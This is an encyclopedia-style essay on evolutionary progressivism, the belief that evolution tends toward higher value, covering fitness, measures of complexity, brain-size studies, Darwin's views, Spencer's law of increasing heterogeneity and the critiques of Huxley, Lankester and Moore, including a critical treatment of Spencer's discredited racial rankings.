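# Evolutionary progress and the denial that evolution tends toward higher value

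## What the belief in evolutionary progress claims

Evolutionary progressivism is the belief that evolution by itself tends toward forms of higher value. Its proponents see the history of life, from single cells to animals with large brains, as one of improvement, and most expect the improvement to continue. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer stated the belief as a law that the simple becomes complex. The biologist Julian Huxley and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later based it on the rise of mind, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has extended it to machines. Its critics have included Julian's grandfather T. H. Huxley, the philosopher G. E. Moore, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

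The belief claims that complexity or mind has risen, that a general cause produced the rise, that what rose is good, and that it will keep rising and stay good. These four claims need different kinds of evidence. Fossils can provide evidence about whether brains grew, but not about whether the growth was good. All four claims also rely on the ideas of natural selection, fitness and complexity, which tend to imply approval in everyday speech.

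### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring survive. Traits that lead to more surviving offspring then become more common, even if nobody intends it.

The peppered moth is a small and well-studied case. It has a pale, speckled form and a dark one, determined by a single gene. As soot blackened British woodland during industrialisation, dark moths became common because birds overlooked them on dark bark. Since about 1970, with less soot on the trees, the dark form has declined fast. To test whether birds were responsible, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in an unpolluted Cambridgeshire garden and noted, a few hours after sunrise, which had vanished. He died before publishing the results, but Cook, Grant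 and colleagues (2012) analysed them in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* and found that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91% of a pale moth's. Because a wild moth lives for several days, this daily difference adds up, and they calculated that it was large enough to explain the decline. In another unpolluted wood, Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, found that survival was 21% higher among pale moths.

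Fitness is expected success in leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. The success is only expected because even a well-hidden moth can have bad luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. On a simple definition, *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if *x* is more likely than not to leave more offspring than *y*. This definition is incomplete because variation in the number of offspring also matters. A type that leaves two offspring every year multiplies fourfold in two years, whereas a type that alternates between one and three has the same average but multiplies only threefold. Philosophers still disagree over how to write the full formula.

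The *E* in the definition matters most here. A dark moth is fitter than a pale one in a sooty wood and less fit in a clean one, even though neither moth has changed. The definition also has no term for worth. *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* points out that selection need not raise a population's average fitness even when the environment is stable. In a forest, for example, a tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, but once all of them have grown, each needs more energy to support its trunk and gets no more light than before.

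### Complexity and its measures

Complexity is the number of different parts, levels or interactions in a thing. The most common measure counts parts or types of parts, but *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* notes that complexity at one level of an organism is a poor guide to complexity at another. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, observe that counts of genes, cell types and metabolic processes are often inconsistent with each other. They propose another measure, the number of genetically independent traits that contribute to fitness.

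Rock and Wills (2025), in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, score a system separately on how many parts it has, how different the parts are from one another, and how irregular the pattern of differences is, instead of giving it a single number. The irregularity score draws on information theory. A row of segments that runs ABABABAB takes fewer symbols to describe than a row with no pattern, so it counts as less complex. Mammal skeletons evolved mostly by making existing bones, such as vertebrae, more unlike each other. Mammal brains all contain the same kinds of component but differ enormously in how many there are and how they connect. An animal could therefore rank above another on one score and below it on a different one, so the scores have to stay separate.

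More complexity is not automatically an advantage. *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (2026) argues that complexity beyond what an organism's circumstances require may add nothing except demands on its energy and development.

Even if biologists agreed on one measure, "complexity has risen" would still be ambiguous, because the most complex organism, the average organism and the most common kind can each change differently. Rock and Wills report about 9.7 million neurons for a shrew and about 16 billion for a human (the figures match counts for the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, rather than the whole brain). If one of a hundred species at the shrew's level evolved to the human level while the others stayed the same, the maximum would rise about 1,650-fold and the average about 17-fold, to roughly 170 million, but the most common kind would not change. A progressivist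 who points to humans is talking about the maximum, and would need a further argument to say anything about life in general.

### Four claims, with brains as the example

The trend claim is that complexity or mind has risen over the history of life. An old version for mammals, the Marsh–Lartet rule, holds that brains have grown relative to bodies over time. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested the rule on 1,504 brain and body masses. Because large animals have large brains, they first estimated the brain mass expected for a given body mass. They found that this relationship is curved, with the brains of the largest mammals changing about 44% less per unit of body mass than those of the smallest. They then estimated how fast relative brain mass had changed along each branch of the mammal family tree, and added up the change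 on the path to each species, counting increases and decreases alike. If the species with the most total change also have the largest brains for their size, most of the change must have been increases.

Across all mammals together it had. When Venditti and colleagues let the orders differ, however, they found a trend only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and no sign of one in the remaining mammals taken together. Primates stand out. Brain mass increased on more than 80% of their branches and body mass on fewer than 65%, and the relative increase went on for over 55 million years. So the trend claim is true of primate brains, true of mammals on a pooled analysis, and false of most mammal orders. (Brain mass is also only a stand-in for mind, though biologists often use it as one.)

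The cause claim adds that a general cause, not luck, produced the rise. An increase that keeps its direction for 55 million years is hard to attribute to luck, and Venditti and colleagues credit natural selection. Yet the explanations they suggest, without choosing among them, are particular to primates: social life, diet, unusually long maternal investment, or the eye-guided use of grasping hands. If any of these is right, the primate trend had a cause, but evolution as such has no tendency toward large brains, so the trend claim is true and the cause claim false. If Gould is right that complexity spreads without being driven, the same holds for life as a whole.

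The value claim is that what has increased is good or brings good with it. Suppose the cause claim were true because predators and prey everywhere select for intelligence in one another. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* identifies this kind of coevolution as a likely major driver of brain growth in mammals. Predators and prey would both become cleverer, but whether that made the world better would depend on what their lives were like and on what makes a life good, and brain measurements show neither. A clearer example is the "zero-force evolutionary law" of Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon, which *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution* summarises. It holds that complexity will increase on average in any evolving system where selection and other constraints are absent. This is a very general cause, but it has no bearing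 on worth. In 1988, the biologist Francisco Ayala divided progress into directional change and improvement by some standard, and held that science can address only directional change.

The last claim, the projection claim, is that the rise will continue and remain good. Even if large brains are good and selection built them, selection can also shrink them when conditions change, because fitness is relative to an environment. Some island mammals suggest that this has happened. Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei*, compared the braincases of ruminants using the encephalisation quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size. *Myotragus*, a dwarf goat-like animal of the Balearic Islands with few predators or competitors, scored 0.44. *Hoplitomeryx*, a five-horned ruminant that shared its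 Italian island with crocodiles and a giant eagle, scored 0.68. Orgebin and colleagues suggest that the easier life may explain the smaller brain. However, *Myotragus* may have inherited much of its small brain from its mainland ancestor, and the dwarf fox of California's Channel Islands evolved a relatively larger brain. Still, if the direction depends this much on local circumstances, the primate record is a poor basis for a forecast. The projection claim can also fail if the rise continues but stops being good, a possibility illustrated by Bostrom's argument that complexity can rise while value disappears.

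A believer in evolutionary progress needs the first three claims together. Anyone who takes comfort about the future from the belief needs all four.

### Darwin on progress

Both sides can quote Darwin. Near the end of the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he looked forward to a long and secure future for life. He reasoned that, since natural selection works only for the good of each being, "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to ..." On its face, this sentence contains the cause, value and projection claims. Darwin kept it through the 1872 edition, the last he revised.

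In the third edition, of 1861, Darwin added a section on how far organisation tends to advance, which Darwin Online sets out with its later changes. He complained that naturalists had no agreed meaning for "advance". Some ranked sharks highest among fish because sharks come closest to reptiles, while others ranked ordinary bony fish highest because they are the most fish-like. Darwin favoured the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer's standard, the degree to which an adult's parts differ and specialise. By that standard he expected selection to raise most living things, because specialised organs work better. But he also wrote that natural selection includes "no necessary and universal law of advancement or development", and asked what an earthworm would gain from being highly organised. He thought that a delicate body might be a handicap in simple conditions, and that selection could even remove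 organs.

The firmest denial is in Darwin's letter *To Alpheus Hyatt*, dated 4 December 1872. Hyatt, an American palaeontologist who worked on ammonites, an extinct group of shelled sea animals, had asked how selection could explain the degraded forms that appear at the end of some lineages. Darwin replied that such species might have readapted to simpler conditions. He added that after long reflection he could not avoid the conviction that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists", and that writers seldom define what they mean by progressive development.

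These statements conflict less than they seem to. In the letter, Darwin rejects a drive inside the organism; in the *Origin*, he credits selection, acting from outside, with a general tendency toward specialisation, though one that can fail. He never quite clarified the step from improvement relative to an animal's conditions, which his theory explains, to improvement without qualification, which the word "perfection" implies. The philosopher Michael Ruse emphasised this step in *Monad to Man* (1996), a long history of the idea of progress in evolutionary biology. In Ruse's account, Darwin slid from relative to absolute progress, and many later biologists followed him, extending to nature their faith in scientific and social progress. The philosopher Ron Amundson, reviewing the book, agreed that evolution and progress had been closely linked, but doubted Ruse's further thesis that embarrassment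 over the link had shaped the discipline.

### Orthogenesis

Orthogenesis is the theory that an inner drive, the innate tendency Darwin rejected, carries lineages in a fixed direction whatever their circumstances. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had proposed such a drive toward complexity in 1809, and he explained why simple creatures still exist by supposing that new ones keep arising from lifeless matter. The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it with studies of butterfly colours, in which he saw trends that had no use and that selection therefore could not explain. Henri Bergson's *Creative Evolution* (1907) put a vital impulse, the *élan vital*, behind all of evolution, though Bergson denied that it followed a preset plan. Biologists dropped orthogenesis because it lacked a mechanism. Once they had joined genetics to natural selection in the first half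 of the twentieth century, they could explain adaptation without any aim in the variation itself, and they could explain any straight-line trend in the fossils by long selection in one direction. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson dismissed what remained of the theory as a "mysterious inner force". Some mutations do arise more readily than others, and this can influence the path a lineage takes, but such a bias has no goal. Evolutionary progressivism survived the rejection of orthogenesis because a believer can look for the general cause elsewhere, in competition between organisms or, as Spencer did, in the way forces act on matter.

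## Spencer's law that the simple becomes complex

In *Progress* (1857), published two and a half years before Darwin's *Origin*, Herbert Spencer proposed a single law for everything that develops, from solar systems to music. He began by rejecting the usual view that a change is progress because it makes human beings happier. He called this view "teleological", meaning that it judges events by a purpose, in this case human benefit, and compared it to treating the Earth's geological history as a preparation for human life. He wanted to know what the changes had in common when "considered apart from our interests". His law therefore contains a trend claim and a cause claim, but no value claim.

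### From the embryo to the opera

Spencer modelled his law on German embryology, especially the work of von Baer, whose standard of organisation Darwin also favoured. A seed or egg begins almost uniform in texture and chemistry. Two parts of it come to differ, each part then develops differences within itself, and this repeats until it has become an adult with many tissues and organs. Spencer described this as a change from the homogeneous (alike throughout) to the heterogeneous (made of unlike parts), and asserted that it "is the law of all progress".

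Spencer supported the extension with some twenty-five pages of examples. Astronomers then supposed that the solar system began as a thin, nearly even cloud; it now has a sun, planets and moons that differ in size, speed and temperature. The molten Earth acquired a crust, then seas, mountains and climates. In the simplest tribes, as he pictured them, every man hunts, fights and makes his own tools; rulers, priests and trades appear later, and finally whole towns specialise in lace or stockings. Painting, sculpture and writing all began on the decorated walls of temples and palaces, so a Victorian landscape painting and a copy of *The Times* share a distant origin. Music developed from the beating of sticks into grand opera.

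Spencer uses "heterogeneous" to mean something different in nearly every example: differences in temperature among planets, the number of occupations in a society, the variety of notes in a song. Like modern measures of complexity, these can give conflicting results. Spencer counted the history of writing as evidence for his law because alphabets multiplied, but the change from hundreds of Egyptian picture signs to about two dozen letters was a simplification.

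Of the cases Spencer used to support his law, the history of life was the weakest. Every organism grows from simple to complex, but Spencer saw that this does not settle whether modern organisms are more complex than ancient ones. The fossil evidence was incomplete because three-fifths of the Earth's surface lay under water, geologists had barely examined most of the rest, and heat had altered or melted the oldest rocks. He thought the known facts favored his law, since fish appear in the rocks before reptiles, and reptiles before birds and mammals. But he left the question open, deferring to an authority who held that the evidence justified no conclusion. In a later footnote he named the authority as T. H. Huxley, who would eventually break with him over the moral lessons of evolution. Spencer added that new fossils, especially from America, had since persuaded Huxley that higher types had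 arisen from lower ones.

### Why every cause should complicate the world

Spencer reasoned that a universal law needs a universal cause. Planets, animals and paintings have little in common except that they change, so he looked for the cause in change itself. He found it in the principle that "every active force produces more than one change". When two bodies collide, they move, make a sound, stir the air, compress each other and give off heat. A burning candle produces carbon dioxide, water, heat and light, and each of these has further effects. He concluded that, because effects outnumber causes at every step, the world must have been growing more complicated from the beginning.

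Spencer added that effects multiply faster where things are already complicated. He wrote that the electric telegraph would change almost nothing in a small Hebridean community, whereas in England its results were countless. It follows that complexity grows at an increasing rate, which is close to what Kurzweil later argued about technology.

To apply the principle to life, Spencer imagined the islands of the East Indies rising by stages into a continent. Each upheaval would change the climate and food of every species, but differently on the coast, in the mountains and towards the equator. A thousand species would therefore give rise to several thousand. Most of the new forms, he admitted, would be no more complex than the old ones, and some would be simpler. But occasionally part of a species would encounter more complicated circumstances and become slightly more complex.

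This is a good argument for variety but a poor one for rising complexity. If some lineages gain complexity, some lose it and most stay the same, the average rises only when the gains outweigh the losses, and Spencer gave no reason why they should. Occasional gains might still raise the maximum without any general cause pushing complexity upward.

A more basic gap in the argument is that a force can produce any number of changes and still leave fewer differences than there were before. The candle's flame has many effects, but by the end of the evening the wick and wax are gone and the heat has spread evenly through the room.

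### Human races as evidence

Spencer had left open whether the fossils supported his law, so he turned to human races for evidence that it held across generations of living things. He claimed that Europeans had more heterogeneous bodies than the people he called savages. He said that Europeans' legs were longer and heavier in relation to their arms, whereas Aboriginal Australians had small legs that reminded him of chimpanzees and gorillas. He also claimed that Europeans had larger skulls in relation to their faces and more complex nervous systems. He listed features, such as a flat nose, that he thought European infants shared with adults of "lower" races, and inferred that Europeans had gone through a further stage of development.

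Spencer's argument depends heavily on these comparisons. He conceded that both the law and its cause were hypothetical for earlier life, but held that they could be "actually substantiated" in the human case.

Spencer's comparisons of human races do not support his law. He took the ranking of peoples for granted and then picked bodily features that agreed with it. Unequal limbs are a strange measure of complexity, since a jerboa, a desert rodent with tiny forelegs and very long hind legs, would outrank every human being. He inferred that Europeans had a superior nervous system largely from the range of abilities they displayed, and so treated a difference in culture as a difference in anatomy. But a society can become far more complex in a few centuries while its members' bodies hardly change, as British society did in the century before he wrote. Geneticists have since found that most human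 genetic variation lies within populations and not between them, so there is no ranking of races for a law to explain. Without the races, Spencer's only direct evidence about living lineages is domestic breeds of dogs, sheep and cattle, which have diverged but have not obviously become more complex.

### The attempt to derive the law from physics

In *First Principles* (1862), the opening volume of his philosophical system, Spencer tried to derive the law from physics. He now defined evolution as a process in which matter draws together and loses motion while passing from "an indefinite, incoherent homogeneity to a definite, coherent heterogeneity". The extra adjectives exclude mere disorder, such as that of a shattered vase, which has more unlike parts than a whole one but lacks coherence.

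Spencer based his law on the "persistence of force", his version of the conservation of energy, which holds that the total quantity of force never changes. He claimed to derive several further principles from it. One was the instability of the homogeneous, which means that a uniform thing cannot stay uniform because forces act differently on its different parts. The multiplication of effects, which he had given as the cause in 1857, then increases the differences, and "segregation" sorts like with like, much as a river separates gravel from sand. The process ends in equilibration, a balance between opposing forces.

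The philosopher James Ward attacked the derivation in *Mr. Spencer's Interpretation of Evolution*, one of his Gifford Lectures of the 1890s. He pointed out that conservation of energy requires the amount of energy to be the same before and after a change, but doesn't determine which change will happen, or whether any will. He also denied that the homogeneous is unstable, arguing that a perfectly uniform universe would contain nothing to start a change in one place and not another, so it would remain uniform until something outside disturbed it.

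Ward's point about uniformity matters more for the origin of the universe than for life, because no actual planet or population is perfectly uniform. Partial uniformity does not reliably break down either, as when ink dropped into still water spreads evenly. His point about energy is harder to answer. Energy is conserved both when an embryo grows and when a corpse decays, so conservation cannot explain why growth should be the rule.

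Equilibration is a particular problem for the projection claim. Spencer regarded a living body as a "moving equilibrium", which keeps its internal processes in balance against outside forces. More evolved creatures keep the balance for longer, but the final equilibrium of every organism is death. Similarly, as Ward's lecture makes clear, Spencer's principles allow the universe an era of dissolution, in which structures break up and matter disperses again, before any era of evolution. Force persists through both eras, so its persistence does not favour either. Spencer's physics therefore supports at most a long rise followed by a decline, not a law of unending progress.

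### The evanescence of evil

Near the end of the 1857 essay Spencer called progress "a beneficent necessity". Nothing in the essay supports "beneficent", since he had set happiness aside on its second page. The support comes from an earlier book. Spencer, in *Social Statics* (1851), had devoted a chapter called "The Evanescence of Evil" to proving that evil must vanish. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

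1. All evil is a misfit between a creature and its conditions of life.
2. In every misfit, some faculty is either too strong for the conditions, which do not exercise it fully, or too weak for what they demand.
3. Faculties grow with use and shrink with disuse, and the change accumulates over generations.
4. Every misfit therefore goes on shrinking for as long as any of it remains.
5. So all misfit, and all evil with it, must eventually disappear.

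Spencer applied this to human wrongdoing. He argued that people have kept the character that suited their predatory ancestors, who had to sacrifice the welfare of others to their own. Society needs people who can satisfy their desires without preventing others from doing the same. Spencer attributed crime, fraud and war to what remains of the old character, which he believed social life would gradually remove.

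Spencer wrote that expecting future progress because there had been progress in the past was only "a plausible speculation". He thought a law of progress made it certain, and he considered human perfection as certain as the fact that all men will die. His prediction therefore depends entirely on his claim about what causes progress.

The third premise fails as a general law of inheritance. Some of Spencer's examples, such as a blacksmith's arm thickening or a clerk's writing speeding up, are changes within one life. Only cases such as greyhounds that acquired better lungs over generations in the high Andes bear on inheritance, and selection can explain those, because dogs with better lungs would have left more puppies. In the 1880s the biologist August Weismann argued that the cells which give rise to eggs and sperm are set apart from the rest of the body, so the changes exercise makes to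 a muscle cannot affect them. Spencer went on defending inherited use into the 1890s, but biologists came to side with Weismann. When Spencer reprinted the 1857 essay, he acknowledged in a note that he had originally recognised only inherited use and disuse as a cause of change in species. He thought the essay's argument still held, since effects multiply however organisms adapt. The correction does more damage to the 1851 argument, because selection will preserve jealousy or deceit wherever they raise fitness. Teaching and habit can pass on good conduct without any change in heredity, but a later generation can lose what it was taught.

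The first premise, which defines evil as misfit, has odd consequences. One of Spencer's examples of misfit is a mother who mourns her dead child. By his definition, the evil would disappear just as completely if mothers stopped caring as if children stopped dying. The argument also assumes that people will adapt to a just society. If their actual society rewards cheating, they will exercise their capacity for cheating instead.

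Spencer himself came to doubt the conclusion. When he abridged *Social Statics* in 1892, he changed the chapter's title to "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil" and added a note with three qualifications. Some peoples live in habitats too harsh for any amount of adaptation to make their lives satisfactory. Changes in climate and in the Earth's surface will keep forcing migrations, and each migration begins the adjustment again. And adaptation slows as it nears completion, because the misfit that drives it is shrinking, so that perfection would take infinite time. (He said that he had otherwise made only small verbal improvements, but the step-by-step proof and the comparison with death are both missing.)

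A simple model shows how much he had given up. Suppose the remaining misfit, *m*, shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so that *dm/dt* = −*km*, where *k* is the speed of adaptation. Then *m* approaches zero but never reaches it. If changing conditions also add new misfit at a steady rate *s*, the equation becomes *dm/dt* = *s* − *km*, and *m* settles at *s/k*. On these assumptions, evil persists at a level that depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast its inhabitants adapt.

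### Why more evolved conduct should be better

Spencer made a second attempt to join evolution to value late in his career. Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and traced its evolution through the animal kingdom. A microscopic infusorian swims about at random and survives only while its luck lasts. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and swats flies with a branch. Better-adjusted acts produce more life, and Spencer measured the amount by length multiplied by breadth, so that a cuttlefish may live more than an oyster even if it dies sooner. The argument has this shape:

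1. As conduct evolves, it adjusts acts to ends more effectively.
2. Better adjustment yields more life, for the creature itself, for its offspring and, at the highest stage, for its fellows.
3. Life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain, and on the whole it does.
4. More evolved conduct is therefore better conduct.

Spencer now makes happiness, which he had excluded in 1857, the standard of value. G. E. Moore later accused him of confusing "more evolved" with "better", but the third premise at least gives a separate reason for connecting them.

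That premise has two parts. The first is that pleasure and pain are the test of whether life is worth living. Spencer argued for this at length and claimed that even pessimists accept it. The second is that pleasure predominates, which he openly called an assumption. He did offer a relevant evolutionary argument: animals that enjoyed harmful acts and disliked beneficial ones would soon have died out, so pleasure must generally accompany what sustains life. This plausibly explains which acts feel good, but it doesn't show that a life contains more pleasure than pain. Hunger and fear also keep animals alive, and an animal could spend most of its days driven by them.

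Spencer's own figures cast doubt on whether pleasure outweighs pain. A cod, he wrote, must lay a million eggs for two of its young to reach breeding age. If the young fish feel anything, nearly all of them live briefly and die badly, and the adults' pleasures would have to outweigh a great many deaths. He also recognised that one animal's successful adjustment often means another's failure, since a hawk can raise its brood only by killing small birds. He therefore held that conduct could reach its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies whose members help one another. So "more evolved" conduct yields more life for all only where peace already exists, and Spencer had to explain why peace should come.

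Spencer again explained this by adaptation. Since animals come to enjoy whatever their way of life requires, he inferred that human beings will eventually enjoy every activity that society demands of them, and will do it for pleasure rather than from duty. He conceded that this could not happen while nations still prepared for war, because people would have to adapt to fighting and to peaceful trade at the same time. But by the same reasoning, a society permanently at war would produce people who enjoyed fighting.

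## Why the fittest need not be the best

Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. T. H. Huxley, a zoologist and Darwin's best-known defender, came to think that the phrase had done harm. In a letter of October 1890, which Carr (2020) reproduces in *Huxley bites Spencer*, he complained that many people took "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest". He turned this complaint into an argument in "Evolution and Ethics", his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. He also had a political motive. Spencer held that governments should leave competition among people as free as it is in nature, and Huxley had opposed him on this since 1871, according to *Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to Huxley's writings.

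### Lichens in a cooling hemisphere

In the lecture, Huxley granted that plants and animals had on the whole become better organised through the struggle for existence, but he denied that human beings could therefore rely on the same struggle to improve them. He suspected that people drew that conclusion because "fittest" suggests "best", and "best" has moral connotations. In nature, the fittest are those that suit the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, its plants might become more and more stunted, until the fittest were lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle.

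Huxley had first used the cooling example in 1864, so he did not come to this view late. The example counts against the cause claim because natural selection works the same way in a cold climate as in a warm one. Since it can produce either forests or lichens, it does not guarantee forests. Huxley also rejected the projection claim. He expected the Earth to stop progressing some day and begin to decline, and he doubted that humans could ever prevent it.

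Huxley questioned more directly whether evolution tends toward higher value. He held that pain increases in quantity and intensity as animals become more highly organised, and that it is greatest in human beings who live in civilised societies. If so, suffering increases as minds develop. Huxley offered no measurements and admitted that civilisation also multiplies pleasures, so he left open whether the pleasure outweighs the pain. But a progressivist who cites growing brains as evidence of progress would have to show whether pleasure or pain grew faster.

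Huxley himself thought that goodness comes from resisting the struggle for existence. He called the whole course of natural change the cosmic process. Among living things, it works through this struggle, which favors self-assertion. He contrasted it with the ethical process, the growth of sympathy, law and conscience, which restrain self-assertion. Human ancestors had prospered partly through cunning and ferocity, and their descendants still have these qualities but now punish as crimes many of the acts they lead to. He concluded that social progress depends on checking the cosmic process "at every step".

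Huxley was less clear about the goal of the ethical process. In one sentence he says it aims at the survival of the ethically best, and soon afterwards he says it aims at fitting as many people as possible to survive. A reviewer for The Spectator noticed that these are very different doctrines. A doctor who saves a murderer's life serves the second aim but not the first.

### The garden and the colony

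Huxley (1894), in the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics*, used his garden on the Sussex downs to explain why the fittest need not be the best. Outside its wall grew gorse, grasses and weeds, as they had for thousands of years. Inside grew imported trees, vegetables and flowers, which would disappear within a century or two if nobody tended them. The wall would decay, animals would trample the beds, and native weeds would choke what remained. The weeds are fitter in the exact sense that they survive better there without help, but no gardener thinks this makes them better plants.

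Natural selection adapts plants to their conditions, whereas a gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants by watering, sheltering and thinning them. A gardener can also keep improving plants after the struggle between them has ended, by breeding only from those closest to an ideal. Breeders turned wild kale into cabbage this way, and the cabbage is an improvement by their standard. Natural selection involves no ideal, so its products are not improvements in that sense.

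Huxley rejected the idea that people could breed one another by the same method. He imagined a colony run by an administrator as superior to people as people are to cattle. Peace and plenty would make the population grow, and once the land was full, the administrator would have to get rid of the surplus or let the struggle for existence return. Huxley thought no human being had the intelligence to choose whom to remove. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look at a hundred children under fourteen and tell which would make good citizens. He also feared that people who grew used to disposing of the weak would lose the sympathy that holds a society together. This left the gardener's other task, improving conditions.

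He supported this conclusion with English history. Civilisation had changed enormously since the Tudors, yet he saw no sign that inborn character had changed, because the people in Shakespeare's plays were recognisably like Victorians. He supposed that at most 5% of the population faced anything like a struggle for existence, and that these people had children before the struggle killed them. The appeal to Shakespeare is impressionistic, but if a society can improve so much in three centuries with almost no help from natural selection, its improvement is no evidence for evolutionary progressivism.

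### Animals that became simpler

Huxley's frozen hemisphere was imaginary, but zoologists knew of real lineages that had lost complexity. In *Degeneration* (1880), E. Ray Lankester complained that his colleagues assumed selection either improves animals or leaves them as they are, with parasites the only exception. He distinguished three results: balance, in which structure stays the same; elaboration, in which it becomes more complex; and degeneration, in which it becomes simpler because the animal has adapted to "less varied and less complex conditions of life". He counted a change as degeneration only if it left the whole animal simpler than its ancestor, so the loss of one organ was not enough.

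Lankester's most extreme case is *Sacculina*, a parasite of crabs. It hatches as a nauplius, a tiny swimming larva with three pairs of limbs. The shrimp he compares it with starts in the same form, then grows more limbs and a jointed body. *Sacculina* instead becomes a sac of eggs that absorbs food from the crab through root-like threads. A barnacle also starts as a nauplius. It then fixes its head to a piece of wood, its eyes waste away, and it uses its legs to sweep food into its mouth.

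Sea squirts were a more surprising example. The adult is a leathery bag that filters seawater, but in some species the larva is a tadpole with gill slits, a nerve cord along its back, an eye inside its brain, and a notochord, the flexible rod that comes before the backbone in vertebrate embryos. Lankester concluded that sea squirts descend from much more elaborate animals and are degenerate relatives of fish, frogs and human beings. Geneticists have since confirmed that sea squirts and vertebrates are closely related. Lankester relied on larvae because he believed a growing animal repeats the forms of its ancestors in order. Biologists later abandoned this as a general law, but a distinctive larva that several groups share is still good evidence of kinship.

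Lankester listed four conditions that lead to degeneration: parasitism, living fixed in one place, feeding as plants do, and extreme smallness. Each leaves some organs with little or no use. He added that many animals skip their ancestral stages as they develop. If sea squirts had lost their tadpole stage, nobody would have suspected their history, so other animals that look primitive may be simplified too. Lankester suggested sponges, corals and starfish, but he based this mainly on their habits, which are much weaker evidence than a surviving ancestral stage.

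As The Spectator pointed out in its review of the book, degeneration illustrates natural selection and does not conflict with it. The known cases show that selection does not always increase complexity. But no list of striking examples could show whether gains in complexity outnumber losses.

The word "degeneration" implies a judgement, as "fittest" does. Barnacles are simpler than their ancestors, but they flourish on coasts worldwide, and whether they are worse off is a separate question. Lankester conflated simplicity with being worse off when he wrote about human beings. He warned that Europeans were "as likely to degenerate as to progress", and might become intellectual barnacles if they gave up reason for comfort and superstition. Prejudice and dogma could cause this without any change in heredity.

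The novelist H. G. Wells took these ideas to a wider public. He had studied under Huxley, and McNabb (2015), in *The Beast Within*, finds a clear influence of Huxley on Wells's views of human evolution. In an 1891 essay, "Zoological Retrogression", Wells mocked the belief in steady ascent as "excelsior biology", from the Latin for "higher". According to a *Biographical Essay* published by Birkbeck, University of London, his writing in this period aimed mainly to challenge optimistic readings of Darwin.

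In *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller finds that humanity has split into two species by the year 802,701. The Eloi are childlike and feeble, because comfort has made strength and intelligence unnecessary, and the Morlocks tend machines underground and eat the Eloi. Millions of years later, under a dying sun, little remains except lichens and a few low creatures, much as in Huxley's cooling hemisphere. Although a novel is not evidence that this will happen, the theory of natural selection allows such a future, and few readers would call it progress.

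### "More evolved" and "better"

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, in "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), also used the example of a cooling Earth. Darwin's theory, he wrote, would explain equally well how a species that people consider far lower could outlive humanity. His main argument, however, has nothing to do with climate:

1. If "better" meant "more evolved", it would be as pointless to ask whether a more evolved thing is better as to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried.
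2. People who understand both terms can sensibly ask whether a more evolved thing is better.
3. So "better" does not mean "more evolved".
4. Anyone who infers that something is better because it is more evolved therefore needs a further reason.

Moore called the mistake of defining goodness as a natural property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved, the "naturalistic fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used the same argument against Spencer in passing, and that Moore made it central to his ethics.

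Huxley's point about the lichens is factual, while Moore's is logical. If the climate on some planet stayed mild and every lineage grew more complex, Huxley's example would not apply there, but it would still make sense to ask whether the planet had become a better place. If "best" meant "fittest", the lichens of a frozen Europe would be the best plants it could have. The example would then trouble nobody, because it persuades only people who already judge plants by some standard other than survival.

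Moore allowed that the more evolved might be better, and that believing this is not a fallacy. But those who believe it have to find out in which respects the more evolved is better, since an improvement on the whole can include many changes for the worse. He also doubted that evolution from lower to higher was a law of nature. Under other conditions the same laws would produce the reverse, so the ascent to humanity might be a temporary accident. If he was right, the value claim could be true of the past and still not support the projection claim.

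One of many objections to the argument from meaning is that a correct definition need not be obvious, so a question can seem open even when the definition settles it. Another is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. These objections count against Moore's larger conclusion that goodness is not a natural property, but they give little support to evolutionary progressivism. Chemists had to show by experiment that water is H₂O, and a progressivist would need a comparable argument that goodness is the same thing as being highly evolved.

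Moore was less successful against Spencer himself. Weinstein (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Spencer, thinks Moore's charge of fallacy is mistaken. Moore hesitated over the charge because he found Spencer's language loose and conceded that Spencer often seemed to treat pleasure as the real test of goodness.

### The reply that morality evolved

Huxley's first critics attacked the opposition he drew between nature and morality. Spencer, in a letter to the *Athenaeum*, asked what had produced ethical man, if not the cosmic process. The philosopher Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), quoted the question and agreed that Huxley had put himself technically in the wrong.

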